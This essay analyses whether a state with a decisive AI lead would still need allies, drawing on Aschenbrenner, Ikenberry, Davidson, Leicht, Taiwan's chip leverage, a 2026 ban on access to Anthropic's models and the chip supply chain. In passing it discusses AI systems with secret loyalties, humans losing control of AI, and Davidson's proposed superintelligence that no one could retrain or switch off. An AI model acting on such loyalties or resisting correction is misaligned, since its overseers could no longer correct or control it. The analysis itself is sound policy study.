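Aschenbrenner proposes a deal with rival states rather than conquest, but only after the United States and its democratic allies have secured a clear lead. He thinks a treaty limiting AI would be unstable during a close race, because a country that broke it could gain a decisive lead within months. Once it is obvious that the allies will win, he writes, "that's when we offer a deal to China and other adversaries". The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries received help with civilian nuclear technology and American military power backed the rules.

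If a refusal could no longer hurt the leader, it is unclear why the leader would offer anything. One reason is that the offer comes when victory is certain but not complete, and Aschenbrenner wants to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" by the losing side to sabotage the winner. At that point the leader can do without its rivals' help, but it still needs them not to attack. He also fears that new weapons of mass destruction will become cheap enough for terrorists and rogue states. Policing the whole world for these weapons would probably be easier if other governments enforced the rules at home. His moral reason is that nobody can be sure of having the right values, so he wants very different ones to survive. The leader might also give up very little, since an economy run by superintelligent machines could easily share medicines or software.

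Rivals can foresee that the leading state will no longer have to fear sabotage once it has won. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* warns that a country about to pull ahead may have no way "to credibly commit not to completely disempower" the others afterwards. Patell and Guest argue that a bad reputation might not hurt a state that no longer needs partners, so the risk of one might not deter it either. The offer would then depend on how much the leading state still valued help with policing weapons, and on whether its leaders shared Aschenbrenner's principles.

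Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, both write about an alliance of democracies, and Aschenbrenner does not claim that the United States could do without its allies. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that Mateusz discusses, Amodei proposes sharing the benefits of AI with countries that support the alliance's efforts to promote democracy. The stronger conclusion, that the leading state would need no others, comes from accepting both writers' expectations about machines and following the substitution argument to its end.

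### What the argument assumes

That conclusion depends on four premises. If any of them is false, either other states keep something to bargain with or no state can dominate them.

For this view to hold, machines must replace physical work as well as mental work. Suppose AI ran the leader's laboratories, offices and army, but one foreign company still made a machine essential for producing advanced chips. The company's government could then bargain over the value of the entire automated economy, because all of it would depend on those chips. Partial automation could even strengthen whoever controls the last scarce input. Relevant evidence includes efforts to move chip production home, estimates of how fast an automated economy could expand, and the experience of occupiers who had to govern without local staff.

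The lead also has to last, and Aschenbrenner was far from sure that it would. He thought security at American AI companies in 2024 was so weak that China could steal their main algorithms or even a finished system. Whether the lead lasts also depends on how fast AI spreads and whether the leading state could shut down rival programs and keep them shut.

This view assumes that the machines will obey the state that owns them. Amadori and colleagues write that this assumption separates people who expect one country to dominate from people who expect humanity to lose control. An AI could also obey the wrong person. Forethought warns of AI systems with secret loyalties, and an entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. A ruler might then worry about robot soldiers much as Roman emperors worried about their guards. Tests of whether AI systems follow instructions and the reliability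 of autonomous weapons both bear on this assumption.

Finally, the state has to be able to act as a single, coordinated actor. Grace notes that AI could become more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different owners would use it for different purposes. Amadori and colleagues doubt that the winner of an AI race could count on staying stable at home. Companies, courts, voters or rival factions might each stop a government from using its lead. States that rely on oil revenue offer some evidence of how governments behave when they depend less on their citizens. According to the "intelligence curse" argument, income from AI would have a similar effect.

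If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%. At 70% each, it would be 24%. But the premises are probably not independent. AI that could run every factory would also help its owner stay ahead, so the first two premises may well be either both true or both false. But the same ability might also make the machines harder to control and give factions at home more to fight over.

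## The view that the leader would still need other states

The substitution argument fails if a leading state still needs something important that only other states can provide. Some critics think it would, because empire is expensive and no lead lasts forever. Others expect its rivals to stay too close behind for it to dominate them. Taiwan's foreign minister points to the hardware that the United States buys from his country. But most of their evidence comes from the past or the present, and the substitution argument is about a future in which machines can do much more. To answer it, critics have to show that the leader would still need something from other states in the long run.

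### The cost of empire

Ikenberry made his case in 2005, when American power looked unmatched. The Bush administration had claimed a right to attack threats before they had fully formed, and had warned other great powers not to challenge America's military lead. Some writers condemned the United States as an empire, though the historian Niall Ferguson approved of an American empire.

Ikenberry accepted that primacy made it easier to act alone. If talks broke down, the United States lost less than its partners, and they had no other superpower to turn to. It could therefore deal with countries one at a time and reward those that cooperated, an arrangement he called "hub and spoke". Singapore, for example, supported the war on terrorism and got a free-trade agreement. Washington also sought separate deals with dozens of governments to get around the International Criminal Court.

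He thought running the whole world this way would take too much effort, because each deal has to be negotiated even when the stronger side wins. During the occupation of Iraq, the United States could not call on trained reinforcements from its major NATO partners, which had stayed out, so it had to press governments individually to send troops and then not to withdraw them. Countries too weak to form a rival alliance could still obstruct American policy, and elected leaders could win votes by doing so.

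Primacy can also reduce what a leader has to offer. Once the Soviet threat was gone, many countries needed American protection less. A state that used AI to disarm every dangerous country would have the same problem, because it would be the only state left for its allies to fear.

Ikenberry saw three incentives for the United States to follow common rules: economic interdependence, the wish to preserve its power, and its political tradition. A permanent lead would not affect all three in the same way.

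States would remain interdependent, at least at first, even if one gained a decisive AI advantage. The more countries trade, the more each one's goals depend on what the others do, and standing rules save them from negotiating from scratch each time. A state could stay ahead forever and still want foreign governments to keep their ports open or contain an epidemic. Its incentive to keep common rules would mostly disappear only if it also became self-sufficient. But AI might weaken that incentive sooner, because automated diplomats could perhaps negotiate with 190 governments at once, and common rules would then save less effort.

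The wish to preserve its power would give a leader with a decisive AI advantage less reason for restraint. Restraint encourages weaker states to acquiesce, which benefits the leader as long as their resistance could hurt it. Ikenberry also wanted the United States to prepare for the time "after unipolarity" by drawing China into regional institutions and establishing favourable rules while it still could, but a leader that would never decline would not need these preparations.

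Political tradition could restrain a leader however long its lead lasted, even if it did not need other states. Ikenberry argued that Americans see the rule of law as the basis of legitimate government, abroad as well as at home, and have little desire to run colonies. But this restraint would not give other states anything to bargain with, and a leader with a different tradition might lack it. Some of the public's dislike of empire may also come from its casualties and taxes, which automation would reduce.

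But a state that gave up its insurance against decline would have to be very sure that it would never need it. In the earlier illustrative figures, automation leaves the leader with 9 points of enforcement, lost output and resistance, while the bargain requires 30 points of concessions. The bargain would be better only if future risk alone exceeded 21 points. If the leader would lose 200 points by losing its lead among resentful states, a chance of just over 10% would be enough. Leaders can easily misjudge such chances. In 2005 Ikenberry thought China might become a peer later in the century. About twenty years later, *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, already described AI as a field that the United States and China dominated together.

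The rules that the leader sets also have to protect it after it declines. Ikenberry assumed that the decline would be gradual and that rising powers would find the old rules worth keeping. A rival that overtook the leader through a sudden advance in AI might be strong enough to ignore them. The former leader would then have given up resources for protection it never received, so even a state that doubted its own future might prefer to use those resources to stay ahead.

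### Rivals who are only slightly behind

In July 2025 the American government published an AI action plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that the plan treated AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor, but that neither America nor China can achieve true dominance.

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain why there might be no point in AI development at which the leader can dominate every rival. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every kind of mental work.) They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Dominance may depend on how many levels separate two states, so a state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Supporters of a race seem to assume instead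 that some level will let a state dominate every state below it, even one just a level behind. If dominance depends on the gap, very advanced AI could give a decisive advantage over a country with today's systems, but the leader might never face a rival that far behind.

Followers can stay close to the leader in several ways. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Brundage and Werner, who argue that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. A follower can also train its model on a stronger model's answers (distillation) or steal the stronger model. On a common five-level security scale, AI companies in 2025 reached about level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would reliably stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

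The leader must also turn its AI into military power. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe think it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. They base this on the history of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses throughout an economy. On this view, military strength still depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and robotics has advanced too slowly to produce them fast enough.

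Electricity shows why the process can take so long. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories got most of the productivity gain only in the 1920s. At first, many owners just replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The bigger savings came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. Armies likewise have to change their training, supply and command as well as their equipment.

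Suppose that a rival is one year behind and that building a new kind of army takes ten years at a steady pace. After five years, the leader has half of its new army and the rival has 40% of its own. The leader is always stronger, but it never has a finished new army while the rival has only its old one. If building the army takes six months instead, the leader has its whole new army for half a year before the rival starts building. Ding and Dafoe's argument therefore matters most if rivals can catch up faster than the leader can build. It would matter much less if AI designed the weapons and ran the factories.

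Countries further behind have made a similar bet. Segal writes that middle powers, including the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states, hope to become strong in some part of the AI industry, such as chips, energy or talent. They also hope that using AI throughout their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. Segal doubts this will work if models keep needing huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and if AI can rapidly improve itself. The gap could then become too wide for these countries ever to close.

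A leader's advantage in capability can grow even if its rival stays the same number of months behind. If the rival is always twelve months behind and AI capability, however measured, doubles every year, the leader is twice as capable. If capability doubles every month, the leader is about 4,000 times as capable. The evidence that rivals have usually followed closely comes from a period when humans did most of the research, so it is of little use for judging how much a year's delay would matter once machines do it.

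Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make humans more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no state would hold the advantage. This is a good reason not to race, but it does not help other states bargain with a leader that keeps control.

Their argument does show why a state might need its rival's cooperation before anyone has won. In one of their comparisons, each state gets 3 points if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. They lowered the reward for racing alone from 4 to 3 to allow for the chance that it would not bring domination. Although they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, on these figures it is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. A cautious government would therefore want some assurance from its rival before it slowed down.

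### The supplier's case

Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, published "America's AI Ambitions Depend on Taiwan" in Foreign Affairs on 3 November 2026. Lin argued that the United States leads the world in AI models, research and investment, but that its contest with China also extends to power generation, servers and practical applications (Voice of America, 2026). He used a comparison from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, who describes the AI industry as a cake with five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Lin wrote that the United States must have an advantage in every layer to win, and that it needs Taiwan to achieve this.

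Lin (2026) had used the same image in June, in *Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race*, and added, "If any single layer is missing, the entire system collapses." If so, a country that supplies one layer can be essential to an industry it does not lead. In November he was also answering President Trump's repeated claim that Taiwan "stole" America's chip industry. Lin replied that Taiwanese manufacturing lowers American costs and quickly turns Silicon Valley's designs into products.

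The State Department's response was friendly but did not go as far. A spokesperson told Voice of America that Taiwan was America's fourth-largest trading partner and a world leader in advanced manufacturing, and that the United States could benefit from engagement with it. The spokesperson also welcomed the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's plan to invest a further $100 billion in the United States, which would help build factories that make the country less dependent on Taiwan.

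Lin has an interest in calling his country indispensable, but some Americans agree. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that American leadership in AI depends on Taiwan's suppliers, and that Washington should use this dependence to persuade Americans and Beijing that the island's stability matters. Fan (2026), in *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*, reports that David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told a forum in Taipei that Taiwan's role was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future. That time limit is important because the substitution argument is about what happens later.

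Taiwan's government is trying to preserve other countries' dependence on its chips. Its deputy foreign minister, Francois Wu, said in December 2025 that Taiwan planned to keep making the most advanced chips at home (Taipei Times, 2025). Many people regard the industry as a "silicon shield" that discourages China from attacking and gives the United States a reason to defend the island. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan also rejected an American request to move half of its advanced chipmaking to the United States, and notes that Taiwan's leverage is greatest while production stays concentrated on the island.

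However, a customer that notices its dependence has a reason to escape it. Goldstein (2026) warns Americans about depending on Taiwan's chips in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*. Chips may be harder to replace than Congo uranium was, because the best ones keep changing. By the time American factories could make today's most advanced chips, Taiwan might be making better ones, so the United States would still need them. This need could last as long as Taiwanese engineers stayed ahead. It would end if the leader's AI learned to design and run the next generation of factories faster than they could.

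Even an essential supplier may be in a weak position to bargain. Taiwan depends on the United States for arms and hopes for its protection, so it would be dangerous for Taiwan to carry out a threat to stop selling chips. Belgium had much the same problem when it sold its uranium. Lin's argument also depends on the race continuing. If the United States needs Taiwan to stay ahead of China, a secure victory over China would remove much of that need.

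### Needs that could outlast the race

The leader's need for foreign customers may last no longer than its need for foreign suppliers. Segal warns that if Washington politicises its relations with AI companies, other countries may mistrust American technology and adopt less of it. This matters while those companies need foreign revenue, but it would matter much less to an economy that could use everything it produced.

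There is a stronger case that the leader would still need other states to refrain from causing harm, because that need could grow as technology improves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI would remain dangerous even if the first AGI turned out to be safe. A later and more powerful system could still escape control, or someone could misuse it, and most remedies work only if several or all of the major developers adopt them. They also expect that better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers build systems beyond today's frontier without enormous data centres. More countries could then build dangerous systems, and outsiders would have less equipment to look for.

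A leader might still try to get this restraint by force, monitoring every country's computers and punishing any government that broke its rules. The need for restraint gives the leader a reason to bind itself only if using force remains difficult or dangerous, even for a state with very capable machines. That could happen if other states could still retaliate, or if finding hidden AI projects required help from local governments and residents.

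## The view that the need is temporary and must be used while it lasts

The United States may need Taiwan's chips today but be able to do without them once machines can do more of the work. Some writers expect this to happen, and think a leading state needs other countries only until it becomes dominant. Those countries would then need to work out what they can obtain before their leverage runs out, and whether they can keep those gains afterwards.

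Buerkli, introducing an interview with Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggests that middle powers may have only a few years to act.

### A promise that has to outlast the need

Suppose an ally sells chips to the leader in return for access to the leader's best AI. In the first period the leader needs the chips, and in the second it can make its own. The chips are worth 100 to the leader and cost the ally 20. Access is worth 60 to the ally and costs the leader 30 in each period, because it uses up computing power. In the second period the leader could also take control of the ally. The leader would then gain 50 and the ally would lose 80.

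| | Leader's total | Ally's total |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 |
| Leader gives access in both periods | 40 | 100 |
| Leader ends access after the first period | 70 | 40 |
| Leader ends access and takes control | 120 | −40 |

Both sides would gain if the leader kept its promise, but by the second period the leader does best by breaking it. An ally that foresees a takeover will refuse to sell, and both sides will end up with nothing.

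The ally could ask for more in the first period, when the leader would concede up to 100. It might demand factories or weapons as well as access, although these would protect it only if the leader could not later seize them or make them useless. Or it could hold something that the leader would lose by breaking its word. A loss of more than 30 would stop the leader from simply ending access, but only a loss of more than 80 would prevent a takeover.

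Uncertainty about the second period would also help the ally. If the leader thought there was a 40% chance that it would need another 100 points' worth of chips, giving up 30 points to keep the ally's goodwill would be sensible. That chance depends on how soon the leader can make its own chips.

### Davidson's plan for middle powers

In a 2026 plan published by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson proposed a way for middle powers to use their leverage. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence, after which the United States might produce as much as 99% of world output. For now, though, it needs allies to beat China.

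In the first stage of the plan, middle powers keep as much economic and military strength as they can while AI improves. Davidson thinks access to frontier models (the most capable ones) matters most. He wants middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. In return, they can supply chips, host secure data centres, invest in AI companies and support American foreign policy. They should also use AI heavily, so that the companies would lose more by cutting them off. But losing access would also hurt the country, perhaps more than the company.

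Access might be enough to keep these countries prosperous. Davidson points out that AI has to be combined with factories, labour, expertise and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies compete and keep their prices low, the owners of these could receive much of the gain. But this argument would fail if American machines could supply the factories and expertise too, as the substitution argument predicts.

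Davidson also suggests that chip suppliers should demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. Losing the centres might well be enough to prevent the takeover in the example. But the United States would be very reluctant to give foreign governments that power, and a superintelligent system might find a way to disable the switches.

The second stage is a fallback in case the United States approaches total dominance anyway. Middle powers would ask it to pause or slow AI development, but Davidson thinks it might refuse, and a pause would only delay the problem. So they would also demand that American developers build superintelligence that would refuse to help crush them. The superintelligence could still help the United States outgrow everyone else, but it would never attack these countries or interfere with their sovereignty.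 In the example, this would rule out the takeover, so the ally could sell its chips and be sure of ending up with at least 40.

Davidson assesses this idea both optimistically and pessimistically. In the optimistic assessment, the United States gives up little, because it can still become as rich as it likes and keep itself safe, and controlling other nations is not one of its important goals. In exchange, other countries trade with it, leave its data centres alone and do not threaten nuclear war.

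On the pessimistic assessment, a binding commitment requires "an insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI". The United States would have to be unable to attack even if it tried to retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one, change the law or bomb the data centres that ran it. This would mean permanently giving military and political power to a machine. Other countries could not verify the commitment just by checking how developers had trained the AI. They would also need to know that no group of humans and other AIs could overpower it, which Davidson compares to predicting the winner of a civil war.

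The assessments differ partly because they describe commitments of different strength. If American developers could retrain the AI, the United States would give up little, but its allies would gain little protection. If nobody could retrain it, the allies would be safer, but Americans could not correct an AI that misjudged what counted as an attack. A commitment that expired after two years would be less drastic. It might protect middle powers through a burst of software progress, after which the leader could need their chips again. However, they would then have to renegotiate with a stronger leader.

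Davidson thinks the realistic scenario is that humans hand over control gradually, with no clear moment at which they can no longer take it back. Because middle powers' leverage shrinks with time, he wants them to start asking now for transparency about how the American government's AI systems are meant to behave, and to argue that military AI should obey international law.

### The dispute over Anthropic's models

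In spring 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Mythos was too good at finding software flaws to release publicly. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the company gave access to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations. The American government also had access.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the government cited national security and disagreed with the company about a flaw that might let adversaries bypass the models' safeguards. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real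 time. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those who lost access without notice, according to The Next Web (2026).

Allied governments responded quickly. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said his country would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Britain spent a weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption from the ban. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) cites a source close to President Trump who told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. American officials indicated they were more likely to relax the ban for the whole world than for Britain alone, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

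At a G7 summit, French President Emmanuel Macron planned to push for European access and led talks on supplying advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). RUSI says the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

American organisations got the models back first. Some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, had never lost their preview version of Mythos, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reports that in late June the government let more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions use Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day.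 The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5* attributes the decision to security commitments Anthropic had made to the government.

The ban covered citizens of Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose companies make the most advanced chips and the machines needed to produce them, so supplying the AI industry did not guarantee access to its products. Allies regained access after a deal between Anthropic and Washington, and there is little sign that they used their own leverage to get it back. Still, the ban was short and had a stated security reason, so it does not show that the United States was ready to abandon its allies.

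Companies can also limit access without a government order. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. According to a ministerial answer of 3 December in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute still has strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and tests the world's most capable models before release.

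### Whether middle powers could turn to China

Davidson argues that middle powers need an alternative to the United States in order to bargain with it, and that China is the only one. If the United States refused them its best AI and China offered its own, they could stop supporting American policy and sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He admits that this is far outside what politicians now consider acceptable, but thinks that could change as governments realise what AI means for their security.

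A threat like this is credible only if the country would be better off carrying it out than staying. For ordinary business software, that may already be true. ORF Middle East argues that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are good enough for most companies and cost much less than American ones. Singapore has built its national AI programme on one. But switching would mainly take some customers away from American companies, and these models might not be good enough for a country trying to defend itself against the best AI.

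Selling advanced chips to China would do the United States far more harm, but would also be very dangerous for the countries selling them. Taiwan would be arming the state most likely to attack it, and Japan and South Korea rely on American protection. American export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. Leicht warned in AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) that a country that settles for cheaper Chinese AI could regret it if restricted American systems later become essential to its security.

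China might also break its promises once it had won. A middle power that changed sides would face the same two-period problem with a different leading state, so threatening to switch in order to get better terms from Washington is probably more useful than switching.

The United States may also try to stop countries from partnering with both it and China on AI. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. According to Brookings, the draft said governments could not combine the agreement with "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with American expectations. Kazakhstan had signed the agreement and also joined a new Chinese-led AI organisation. Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send the letter.

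PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reports that, days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats tried to convince Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies.

### Leicht's more modest advice

Leicht advises middle powers to find something in their economies that AI companies will still need as intelligence becomes cheap, such as chipmaking machines, robots, industrial data or factories. Leicht says they should trade it early for access to AI and protection, because the terms will get worse as AI becomes more important. This strategy requires less trust in a distant promise than Davidson's second stage, and it would leave a country with a stronger industry even if AI proved disappointing.

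He reasons that AI multiplies what an economy can already do. Suppose the United States has 100 units of industrial capacity and AI triples their value, while China has 200 units and weaker AI that doubles theirs. China then leads by 400 to 300. An ally with 50 units, also tripled by American AI, would lift the American side to 450. But if American AI improved enough to multiply capacity by five, the United States would reach 500 and could win without the ally. It could also use AI to build more factories at home.

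Leicht and Davidson disagree about how much influence paying customers have. Davidson thinks AI companies want a bigger market, but Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that each additional user takes up scarce computing power, so a willing buyer has less influence than it would with ordinary software. He also expects security fears and American political aims to restrict access further.

Leicht therefore proposes offering AI companies cheap electricity and good terms for building data centres in return for guaranteed access. A company that broke the agreement would be left with an expensive building and no power. If the American government forced the company to break it, the government would face angry lobbying from its own technology industry. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht says a large data centre usually takes 18 to 24 months, and suggests that a country able to supply a gigawatt within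 one to two years would have a good basis for a deal. However, the agreement would put more pressure on companies than on the government, which issued the order in June.

A country with guaranteed access to frontier AI still has to put it to good use. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

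Leicht used to advise middle powers not to build their own frontier models, but he now thinks they should build them together. Reed reports Leicht's estimate that a group of allied democracies could do this for about $500 billion over four years. That is about $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of the more than $700 billion that Brookings expects five American companies to invest in 2026.

### Buying suppliers one at a time

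Middle powers would also have to stop the leader from making separate deals with them. This is hardest when two countries can supply the same thing. Suppose either of two suppliers could provide all the chips in the earlier example, and each would lose 80 if the leader became dominant. If one sold, it would end up with −40, so both would prefer that neither sold. But if the leader offered a bonus of 50 to whoever sold first, that supplier would end up with 10 and the other with −80, and the leader would still have 70 left.

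The other supplier would gain by paying the first, say, 15 to refuse. The leader could then raise its offer, and the suppliers would have to trust each other enough to agree before either sold.

If two suppliers make different things that the leader needs, either can stop production alone. The leader then has to satisfy or coerce both, and a supplier that holds out may face most of the pressure. Brookings thinks the United States might respond to a joint effort by middle powers with limits on chips and cloud services, tariffs on semiconductors, or pressure through security relationships. It advises middle powers not to use their place in the supply chain as a weapon, because this would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid.

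During the June ban, Britain asked for an exemption for itself, while Macron sought access for Europe. European countries also compete over who hosts new computing centres and which companies benefit. This competition makes it harder for them to compensate a neighbour for refusing an American offer.

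## Whether the leader could make its own chips

Middle powers can bargain over chips only while the leader cannot make its own. No country can make advanced AI chips alone today. The companies that contribute to one are spread over at least half a dozen countries, and several of these companies are chokepoints, meaning production would stop if they refused to supply. Since 2022 the United States has been trying to move more of the work home. Some steps are much harder to move than others, so it helps to follow one chip, such as Nvidia's Blackwell processor, from design to finished product.

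### How an AI chip is made

The United States needs the least help with design. Nvidia, in California, lays out the 208 billion transistors of its Blackwell processor with specialised software, and three companies headquartered in the United States (one of them German-owned) dominate the market for that software. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026), a data book by Taiwan's representative in Singapore, reports that American companies earned 72% of the revenue of chip firms without factories in 2022. When firms with factories are included, American companies accounted for 53.4% of the world's chip sales in 2025, according to IPMI's *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*. But American companies make many of those chips abroad.

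The next step is lithography, which prints the design onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. ASML's subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source, in which a German-built laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, making them give off EUV light. The machine steers this light with mirrors because glass would absorb it. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, which must be smooth to within a fraction of a nanometre (a billionth of a metre).

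TSMC, in Taiwan, does the printing. It repeats cycles of coating, exposing, etching and cleaning for about three months, in a process of more than a thousand steps. Chipmakers name each generation of this process in nanometres, with lower numbers for newer generations. TSMC has about 92% of the market below 5 nanometres by revenue, according to Blackridge Research's *Top 10 Largest Semiconductor Fabs in the World 2026*. Its only close competitors are Samsung and Intel. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that both had 2-nanometre products on the market early in 2026, before TSMC did.

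An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it in quantity. Closelooknet (2026), an anonymous analysis site, expects South Korea to keep 65–70% of the market. Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan, so chips bought from an American company may still be made abroad.

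Advanced packaging then joins the processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a base with dense wiring. TSMC does most of this packaging for AI chips, in Taiwan. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's supply of HBM and of TSMC's main packaging process in 2025, but only about 12% of the supply of advanced processor chips. Memory and packaging therefore limited the number of AI chips that year more than TSMC's wafer plants did.

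Japan supplies many of the materials for chipmaking and some of the machines. Closelooknet puts Japan's share at 91% for EUV masks, which carry the pattern to be printed, and at 88% for the machines that coat wafers with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Other estimates of Japan's share of advanced photoresist are about as high. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, makes nearly all of the insulating film used under high-end processors.

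### Why suppliers are hard to replace

A chip factory needs almost every step to work almost every time. Suppose a chip goes through 1,000 steps and any one failure ruins it. About 90% of the chips will work if each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, but only 37% will if each succeeds 99.9% of the time. Engineers raise the success rate by running wafers, measuring what went wrong and adjusting the machines, and much of what they learn never appears in a manual or a patent.

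The market research firm TrendForce, which Tung cites, thinks ASML is hard to copy mainly because of the supply chain it has built over three decades and the data it gets from customers' factories, rather than because of the machine itself. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology in volume until about 2019.

China has had to try to replace ASML's EUV machines, because the Dutch government has not let the company sell it one. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes 7-nanometre chips by printing the same layer several times with older machines. One of these chips appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023, about five years after TSMC started making such chips. According to Tung, SMIC's best process in late 2025 was still an extension of that generation, whereas TSMC was moving to 2 nanometres. Press reports from 2024 suggested that only about half of SMIC's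 7-nanometre chips worked and that it charged 40–50% more than TSMC. Chinese companies can supply 50–60% of the country's cleaning and etching equipment but almost none of its advanced lithography machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet made a working chip.

The United States would have a much easier start than China. American companies sell nearly half of the world's chipmaking equipment, and foreign suppliers are willing to build factories in America. Still, TSMC took four and a half years from announcing its first Arizona plant to producing chips there in volume, even though it used its own process and its usual suppliers. It blamed part of the delay on a shortage of skilled workers and sent technicians from Taiwan.

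Some materials are much harder to replace than others. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a political dispute. Korean companies replaced much of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride within about two years, but they were still buying most of their advanced photoresist from Japanese firms when Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

Switching between existing suppliers is slow too. OECD analysts point out that a factory's process may be useless for a particular chip even if the process is of the right generation. CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an older study from Georgetown University, warns that Intel's processors cannot directly replace TSMC's in a shortage. Nvidia would have to redesign a chip for Intel's process and test it again, which usually takes more than a year.

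| Step | Main suppliers | How long a replacement has taken, or should take |
|---|---|---|
| Design | American companies, with 72% of factory-less firms' revenue | None needed |
| EUV lithography | ASML, with 100%, using Zeiss mirrors | About 13 years from ASML's first prototypes to use in volume |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with about 92% below 5 nanometres | 4.5 years for TSMC's first Arizona plant; probably longer without TSMC |
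| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | About 5 years for Micron's first new memory plant in Idaho, due to start in 2027 |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | A little over 2 years for a plant that the American company Amkor is building in Arizona |
| Materials | Japanese companies, often with about 90% | About 2 years for a simpler chemical; more than 4 for advanced photoresist |

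### Money pledged and chips made

Biden (2024), in *Statement from President Joe Biden on Final CHIPS Award for TSMC*, said that the United States once made nearly 40% of the world's chips, but by 2024 made closer to 10% and none of the most advanced ones. The CHIPS Act of 2022 was meant to reverse this. Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, puts its budget at $59 billion, two thirds of it for grants and loan guarantees for chip factories. TSMC could receive up to $6.6 billion in grants. Companies also get a tax credit for building chip plants, and in May SEMI (2026), an industry association, asked Congress to extend it for several years.

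TSMC's promised investment has grown much faster than its output. It announced $12 billion in 2020, $40 billion in 2022, $65 billion in 2024 and $165 billion in March 2025. In July 2026 it added $100 billion, for a total of $265 billion. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) describes a plan for ten chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. President Trump said at the groundbreaking for the fifth factory on 4 December that the total had risen to $365 billion. TSMC said afterwards that it was still $265 billion, according to 黃 (2026), in *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億*.

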